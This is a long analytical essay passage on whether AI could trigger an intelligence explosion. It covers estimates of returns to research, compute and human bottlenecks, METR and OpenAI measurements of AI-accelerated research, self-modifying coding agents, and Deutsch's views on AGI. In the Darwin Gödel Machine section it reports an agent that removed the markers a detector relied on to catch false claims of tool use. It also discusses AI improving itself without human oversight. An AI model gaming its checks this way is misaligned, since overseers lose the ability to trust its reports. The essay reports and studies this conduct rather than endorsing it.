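Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain the simplest way to estimate r, which is to divide the growth rate of the output by the growth rate of the effort. If software efficiency doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time. For shorter and bumpier records, they developed statistical methods that allow for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks. Forethought lists central estimates from Epoch AI, where all three worked:

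| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play Atari games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |

Most of these estimates of r are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. It is also unclear what to count as effort. For chess, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow group tends to grow faster, so counting only that group makes r look smaller. Erdil and colleagues add that often no measure of effort fits the record significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

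Forethought raised its estimate for language models to between 1 and 4, because the studies of efficiency leave out new abilities and gains made after the first stage of training. It then lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed. Its figures relate software to the total research done so far, so they are only roughly comparable with estimates based on current effort.

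A newer analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues average these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If software now doubles every four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months of full automation. But two of the three 90% ranges for r include values below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, when one would expect them to get in each other's way. The forecast depends on the sizes of λ and β, not just their ratio. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months.

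Cunningham and colleagues put r at almost exactly 1, assuming that AI training efficiency and research effort, counting both people and computing, each tripled every year. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise r to about 2.1. A gain in training efficiency of about 15% raises a model by one point on Epoch's index of capabilities. With r at 1, each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their rough estimate is that each point raises research effort by 9% for recent models.

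These estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from bigger computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms help large models much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, but for very small models the gain could be as little as 20 times. Much of the progress came from the change to transformers, which help mainly at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might therefore find far fewer improvements than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading, that researchers may have invented algorithms for large models because they expected more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different algorithms.

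### When thinking can't replace computing

AI researchers would also need computers for their experiments. If a company ran ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of experiment chips, each would have a tenth as much computing to test its ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, σ (sigma). If computing became 1% more expensive relative to researchers, σ is the percentage by which a company minimizing its costs would cut its computing per researcher. Taxis and drivers have a σ near zero, because another driver is no use without another taxi.

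A standard formula combines thinking T and experimental computing C into research output, giving them equal weight:

R = (½T^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If both start at 1 and only thinking increases, output changes like this:

| σ | Output with 100 times as much thinking | Output with 10,000 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

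When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that no amount of thinking can raise. At 0.5, unlimited thinking only doubles the output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tries to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. Its two models give opposite answers. The baseline model implies that computing and thinking are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not prevent an explosion. The other model, which accounts for the increasing amount of computing needed for experiments on the largest AI systems, gives a σ of about zero.

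This assumption matters a lot. Suppose a company gets ten times as many chips, but its largest models also need ten times as much computing power to train. The company can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if it has to test ideas at nearly full size. More efficient software doesn't automatically solve the problem, because it makes the experiments and the models they have to match more efficient in the same proportion.

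Some evidence suggests that small experiments can be enough. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth as much computing. Good judgement can also reduce the computing needed, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in TasteVal. But Gundlach's findings suggest that small experiments are not always enough. If transformers help large models far more than small ones, researchers who had tested them only on small models could have missed most of their value.

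Even without a ceiling, a fixed supply of chips could keep r below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the middle case, σ = 1, with computing accounting for about two-thirds of research output. A 1% increase in thinking then adds only about a third of a percent to research effort, which cuts the returns to research to a third of their value, below 1. They propose measuring the effect directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

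### Work that machines can't do

Research can also slow down at any step that still needs a person. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, of which 90 go on work that AI could do and 10 on work that it couldn't. If AI does its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes about five times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes 10 days. In general, if AI can do a share s of the work, the total speed-up is at most

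1 / (1 − s)

A share of 0.5 allows at most a twofold speed-up, 0.9 allows tenfold, and 0.99 allows a hundredfold.

If the share stays fixed, AI can give research a large boost but can't cause an explosion. For example, with s = 0.9, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 (the last two from the left-hand column of the earlier table), research effort can't exceed ten times its original level, however good the software gets. Ten times the effort makes progress about four times as fast. But ideas keep getting harder to find, and after software quality doubles four more times, the growth rate is back to where it was before the boost.

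The limit of 1/(1 − s) assumes that every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. But a team can sometimes substitute one kind for another, for instance by running many tests when it has little time to think about which one to run. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the limit for s = 0.9 rises from 10 to 100. There is still a limit for any elasticity below 1.

The share of research that AI can do may also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency, which let AI do the same tasks with less computing, from gains in capability, which let it do new tasks. Efficiency gains speed up only the work that AI can already do, while capability gains raise the maximum speed-up by reducing the work that only people can do. If that work falls from 10% to 5% of the total, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times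 to twenty times. An intelligence explosion remains possible in this model if capability grows quickly enough, but the model omits any shortage of computing for experiments.

AI may also improve only some parts of its own software. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary steps, whose total computing is the sum of what each step uses. If both steps use the same amount and AI reduces one to almost none, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. They therefore expect progress to come in spurts, with rapid gains where results are easy to check, followed by a slowdown until AI starts to help with the other steps. A computer can easily check whether a program runs faster by timing it, but the benefits of a new kind of network may appear only after a long and expensive training run.

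Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Deutsch would presumably include creating new explanations among those tasks. The last tasks to be automated matter most to the speed of research, because automating the first 90% of the work speeds it up at most tenfold, and automating the next 9% can speed it up by up to another factor of ten.

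## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on what people measure, because the work AI can't do limits the overall speedup. In October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Companies can easily count completed tasks and lines of code, but an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI itself improves.

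### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what AI can do by how long the same work takes people. Skilled people first attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records their times. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

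chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, though the agent may need only minutes. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and h is eight hours, the agent should complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

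METR also tried tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The failure to design useful tests resembles the trouble agents have in choosing research questions, because a researcher designing a good test must work out what nobody has measured yet and why it matters.

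The standard tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways in which METR acknowledged that its original tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every answer, agents never have to deal with other agents, few tasks require them to use a scarce resource sparingly, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. In real research, someone who wastes a month of computing on a faulty training run can't simply start again.

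The horizons are also uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an error range of 5 to 66 hours for one model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The trend is therefore better established than any model's exact horizon, unless METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

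### Tasks inside OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two more from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

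| Type of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

Some of the improvement since March may have come from researchers handing over different tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes. This could bias the figures upward if researchers have learned what agents are good at, or downward if they have come to trust agents with harder tasks.

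In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures like these discredit forecasts based on time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark scores would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks suggested.

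The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. Since agents completed nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon on those tasks is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. That difference alone could explain the gap at 50%. At 80%, vague requests and broken tools probably matter more, because they can make an agent fail even on a short task. Naam is right that a company can't safely hand agents 27-hour projects on the basis of METR's figure. But agents that fail often can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher can spot the failures quickly.

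People still direct much of the work. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

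OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. Researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

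These are a few people's recollections, and OpenAI sells Codex, but scientists seldom give away credit for their best ideas. Codex's change to the second researcher's idea sounds like criticism that improved a conjecture, though we would need a transcript to tell whether Codex understood the fault or just proposed a common fix.

### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how far gains on small tasks carry through to finished products. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then compared their later activity.

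The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding the collaborative agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding the independent agents brought it to 180%. The table shows the effect of all three on each stage of the work.

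| What developers produced | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage, the formula that combined thinking and computing becomes:

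output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and the amount of code becomes unlimited, output rises to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. This shows how 17 times as much code can lead to so few extra releases, though it isn't Demirer and colleagues' own calculation, because their model has several stages.

Even the extra releases may not have been worth much. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users hadn't found them. They couldn't measure quality directly or see most software that companies write for themselves. Release counts are also an imprecise measure, since one release may contain ten times as many improvements as another.

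A 30% rise in releases doesn't mean a 30% rise in research progress. Most research code never needs to become a product and only has to run an experiment correctly once. In research, a few results also matter far more than the rest, so an agent that helped find one much better training method could contribute more to progress than one that wrote thousands of routine programs. But writing code is only one in a series of dependent steps at an AI laboratory. Somebody also has to think of a change, find computers to test it on, interpret the result, and combine the change with others in a large training run. If code becomes abundant, more experiments will be waiting for chips and more results will be waiting for someone to understand them.

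OpenAI reports that by October its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its supply of computing had also grown, so the increase can't all be credited to agents. Agents have clearly relieved one bottleneck. Researchers now take so many of their technical problems to agents that one support team stopped holding office hours and went back to improving its systems.

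In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's members to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median answer was 30% of the team's computing. The staffing answer implies, as a rough estimate, that a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, so the agents make each person worth about 1.7 people. Cunningham and colleagues wanted someone to ask research managers a similar question. The survey's trade-offs were hypothetical, though, so respondents didn't have to give anything up.

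The answer is also much lower than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered those reports very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into answering informal polls and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In a randomised trial in 2025, experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Agents are far better now, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

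### The pace of progress

Researchers often measure the pace of AI progress by how quickly the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls. They call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. Estimating it requires comparing models that took different tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues placed models' abilities and tests' difficulties on a single scale, so that the gap between the two predicts a model's score. Models that took both an old test and a new one make it possible to compare results across the two. By comparing abilities with training computing, they estimated that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to about a sixth each year.

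Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because a company can train its final model with relatively little computing after using a lot on the experiments that showed how to do it. If so, a shortage of chips could slow research even when no single training run is especially large.

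AI can account for very little of the historical sixfold rate, since people did nearly all the research behind the models that Ho and colleagues compared. A change in the rate once agents began to help would be better evidence of AI's contribution. Individual cases, such as AlphaEvolve's small savings in training Gemini, don't show how much AI contributes overall.

METR's staff looked for such a change at Anthropic, spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which scores models by the same kind of method Ho and colleagues used. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other sources of error, METR estimated the overall speed-up at about 2 times, though possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its staff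 were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they thought hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain how long it has lasted.

METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He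 agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it's hard to tell exactly how much.

There are other reasons to doubt the size of the effect. The index relies on tasks that are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but points out that the acceleration is clear only when one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Naam argues that part of Anthropic's rise was catching up with its rivals. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that much of the acceleration appears to come from faster growth in spending and other inputs.

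OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, and its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025. That is only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. This comparison may understate AI's effect, because the two periods overlap and the earlier figure may already include some help from AI. Even so, a 17% difference is hard to reconcile with a general doubling of the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

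So AI probably caused some of the recent progress, and perhaps a large part of it at Anthropic. But this doesn't establish a feedback loop, because in the growth model better tools can speed up research for a while even when returns to research are too low to keep it accelerating. To show a feedback loop, METR would have to find that each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. One year of data from one company is too little to show that. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

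### An agent that rewrites its own code

In most of this work, people decide how to use an AI's help in building its successor. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small system that works without people for part of the process. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine" in 2003, a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Nobody knows how to find such proofs for realistic programs, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

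Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at test problems and suggests an improvement to its code.
3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
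4. The system tests the new agent on a few problems, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to fix, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing parts of files. They had also learned to make several attempts at a problem, choose the best, and record what had already failed.

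Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification mattered by having the original agent make all the changes. In a separate test of the archive, they always built on the latest version. Both variants did worse than the full system. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

The program around the language model improved, but the model's parameters never changed. The tests and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring also stayed fixed, and the agents could not choose to work on anything other than coding. Because rewriting an agent is a coding task, getting better at the tests also made the agents better at rewriting themselves. An agent that got better at writing poetry or studying yeast wouldn't get better at rewriting itself as a result.

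In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on to catch these false claims. If agents could also rewrite the tests, it would be even easier for them to raise their scores without improving.

Later work has changed some of the fixed parts. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system chooses parents by their descendants' results. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents edit both the part that does the task and the procedure that proposes and makes changes. This extended the method beyond coding, and the agents added a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. People still chose the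 tasks and how to score them, and the underlying language model stayed the same. Replacing it would mean training a new model, which takes far longer and costs far more than editing a program.

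## What each view implies for machines that improve themselves

If AI agents learn to train their own successors, some later generation may think far faster than any person. David Deutsch expects machines to create explanations one day, but he denies that even machines that think faster than people could create explanations that people cannot understand.

### The universality argument

Deutsch concludes from the universality of computation that AGI is possible, and also that people could understand whatever an AGI discovered. In his 2019 chapter, he reasons that the human brain is itself a universal computer, so people can think anything an AGI can. He says the only differences are in speed and memory, which technology can even out.

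The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The LessWrong thread *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply from *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Part of the world would be inexplicable to us only if we lacked something no computer could supply. He considers that claim an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the Greek myth of Persephone.

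One reader in the thread objected that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, the reader could probably calculate an enormous number by following rules, but wouldn't learn much. The time needed is also a problem. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 simple operations a second. Someone who took ten seconds over each operation would need about 300 million years to work through one second of the chip's activity, and longer than the age of the universe to work through 44 seconds.

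Deutsch's view doesn't require anyone to do this, because an explanation is usually much shorter than the search that produced it. Einstein took about eight years to find general relativity, and students now learn it in a few months. The compact edition of the Riemann proof leaves out more than 99% of the original lines. So the practical question is whether somebody can find a short enough version of a machine's discovery.

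Another reader doubted that we could ever know that people are universal explainers, since nobody can point to an idea that no human can think of. In the interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers a similar doubt by saying that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. This is a good reason to keep trying to understand what machines produce, but it doesn't guarantee that we will succeed.

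### Keeping up in practice

Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted that interview, disputed that people can easily expand the speed and memory of their brains. The conversation moved on before he gave his reasons, but some are obvious. An engineer can copy a program onto a faster chip as soon as the chip is available. Nobody knows how to do this for a brain, and surgeons would have to test any implant slowly on volunteers. Deutsch guesses that one could give an ape a human mind, but only by making intricate changes to its neurons. Expanding human brains may be possible in principle, but that would not help someone competing with a fast AGI next year.

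Deutsch replies that people can use a computer faster than a brain to speed up their own thinking. People have used technology this way since they invented writing and tallying. But a tool speeds up only the part of the work that people hand over to it, which is partly why AI tools have raised code output on GitHub far more than the number of releases.

A large difference in speed could also decide a conflict before people caught up. An AGI that ran 1,000 times as fast as a person would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. A comment thread under Häggström's *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022) reproduces his answer to Deutsch's claim that humans and AIs will always be equal "in every important sense". He argues that even if people can in principle understand everything, they now have plenty of shortcomings that an army of robots could exploit. He compares Deutsch's view to believing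 that a universal explainer can't lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion.

The person Häggström was arguing with denied that Deutsch had made such a silly claim, and was partly right, since Deutsch writes that AGIs could be very dangerous, just as humans are. But Häggström is right that equal potential doesn't mean equal power, and Deutsch's "in every important sense" goes too far.

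The same commenter quotes a defender of Deutsch who estimates that an AGI with 1,000 times a brain's processing power would be roughly as good as 1,000 people. The defender meant this to make superintelligence sound less alarming. In the growth model, however, a rapidly growing supply of ordinary researchers is enough to cause an explosion if the returns to research are high.

Deutsch has a better reply about the pace. In Walker's 2023 *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he said that people expect runaway AI because they imagine it improving its own hardware. Improving hardware takes science, and experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Pinker gave the example of clinical trials, which have to wait for patients to get better or worse. This is convincing for medicines and new chips, but less so for software, because an agent can test a change to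 a program in minutes. It still needs computers for large training runs, though.

### Can anyone forecast the growth of knowledge?

One of Popper's arguments seems to rule out any forecast of an intelligence explosion. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict what they will know only later. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain his prediction, he has to describe a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so he invents the wheel. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines too. If he was right, a self-improving AI couldn't predict what its tenth successor would discover.

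In the dialogue hosted by Walker, Deutsch says that if you had asked someone in 1900 what knowledge people would use to generate electricity in 2000, they would never have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom.

But the argument is about predicting what people will discover, and researchers can forecast the rate of progress without describing any discovery. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. For decades, chip engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, although nobody at the start could have described the later methods. Popper also allowed predictions about what will happen under stated conditions. The growth model predicts that progress will accelerate if returns to research stay above 1 and nothing else runs short.

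His argument is a stronger objection to estimates of whether the returns will stay there, since this depends on how hard it is to find ideas that nobody has had. Deutsch says fundamental discoveries use up easy ideas but also open new fields with easy ideas of their own. Quantum computing, for instance, couldn't have been an easy topic in 1850, because it needed both quantum theory and computers. A new fundamental discovery could suddenly raise the returns to AI research, and a long period without one could lower them.

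Deutsch grants that extrapolating a trend is sometimes a kind of explanatory knowledge. Pinker cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that commentators with big ideas forecast worse than people who collect all the data they can and adjust their estimates. Deutsch replied that people with good explanations make money from them instead of writing newspaper columns. Tetlock's research is still a reason to take measured trends in AI seriously for the next year or two, but forecasting many generations of self-improvement requires much more than a trend.

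Popper's argument also counts against confident predictions that AGI is far away. Deutsch guessed in 2023 that it would not arrive for "a very long time yet", because he saw no sign of it. But he suspects that only one idea is missing, and nobody can know when someone will have it.

### Amodei's waiting period

Governments therefore have to make rules before they know whether an explosion is coming. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a speed limit. He says companies already use AI in many small ways to build better AI, such as writing code to filter data. The other extreme, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, is a model building its successor, which then builds another, without people intervening or understanding what is happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon, and that no company should allow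 it.

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies could still use the model for safety work during the wait. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

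The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which could grow longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if six generations separate us from an AI nobody can stop, 14 days per generation would gain 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do.

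A longer wait would have more effect, especially late in an explosion. The table shows a hypothetical case where one generation takes six months, each of the next five takes half as long as the one before, and no progress happens during the waits.

| Wait after each generation | Time for all six | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 days |
| 14 days | 15 months | 20 days |
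| 60 days | 24 months | 66 days |
| 90 days | 30 months | 96 days |

A 90-day wait would make the first generation take about 1.5 times as long and the sixth 16 times as long. The rule would slow progress most when people would otherwise have the least time to study each model. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep doing research with their older models. The rule's effect would also depend on what counts as "significantly" more capable, since a company might try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

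### If AI can't create explanations

If Deutsch is right about today's methods, AI will speed up research, but the share of research that depends on people for new problems and explanations will limit how much. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* that a commenter quotes under Häggström's post, Deutsch expects machines to take over the "perspiration" phases of thinking.

In Deutsch's example, a machine built in 1900 that couldn't think of uranium might have made excellent steam engines but would never have invented nuclear power. He told Walker that even small improvements within a fixed set of ideas eventually reach a dead end. If he's right, AI research would move in bursts. Someone would think of a new type of network, agents would quickly work through its possibilities, and progress would slow until a person had the next idea.

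The number of original thinkers and their freedom to work would then matter more than the number of chips. Deutsch blames the funding and career systems of modern science for suppressing fundamental research. He also notes that population has never been the biggest factor in the rate of progress, citing ancient Athens. A government that wanted faster progress would do well to fund people to work on basic questions, especially once AI agents had freed them from routine work.

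If AI can't create new explanations, Amodei's waiting period would prevent little, because full recursive self-improvement couldn't get far. Deutsch regards the safety of such AI as ordinary engineering. With driverless cars, for example, the public decides how much safer than human drivers they must be, and engineers meet that standard. But such an AI could still help someone make a biological weapon, so the testing and risk assessments that Amodei also proposes would be worthwhile.

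### If AI can create explanations

If AI can create explanations, the growth model applies without that human limit. Progress could then accelerate if returns to research and the supply of chips allow it.

Deutsch's view of AGI implies that an intelligence explosion would happen only if enough AGIs chose to do AI research. He regards an AGI as a person, so he told Walker that making one perform huge computations for us would be slavery, and that the most likely AI disaster is a slave revolt. He wants AGIs to have full human rights and to join society as members. A company's millions of AGI researchers would then be employees who could resign, and some might prefer to study music or ancient history.

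Pinker argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so engineers could ask a capable machine for a new melody or a cure without giving it any desire for freedom. Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. A machine looking for new sources of electricity in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, batteries and sunlight, and to choose well it would have needed values it could change.

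This shows that a creative machine must be free to change its plans, but not that it must be free to abandon the task. The physicists of the Manhattan Project tried several routes to a bomb, and most never gave up the goal of building one. Deutsch might reply that they were free to give it up, and that one of them, Joseph Rotblat, did resign. Nobody yet knows whether a machine without that freedom could be as inventive, so a company shouldn't assume either answer.

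Being able to create explanations doesn't guarantee rapid progress either. Deutsch blames the long stagnation of early humans on cultures that punished new ideas, and he credits the Enlightenment's traditions of criticism with ending it. A million copies of one AGI, all trained to agree with their developers, might stagnate in the same way, even though they would count as a million researchers in the growth model.

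Rights would also complicate copying. Deutsch points out that an AGI that makes a running copy of itself has to share its possessions, including its hardware, with the copy. If each copy were a person, a company couldn't simply delete a million of them when a project ended. Yet Deutsch offers no test that a court could use to decide whether a system is a person, and the company would have a strong financial reason to deny that it is.

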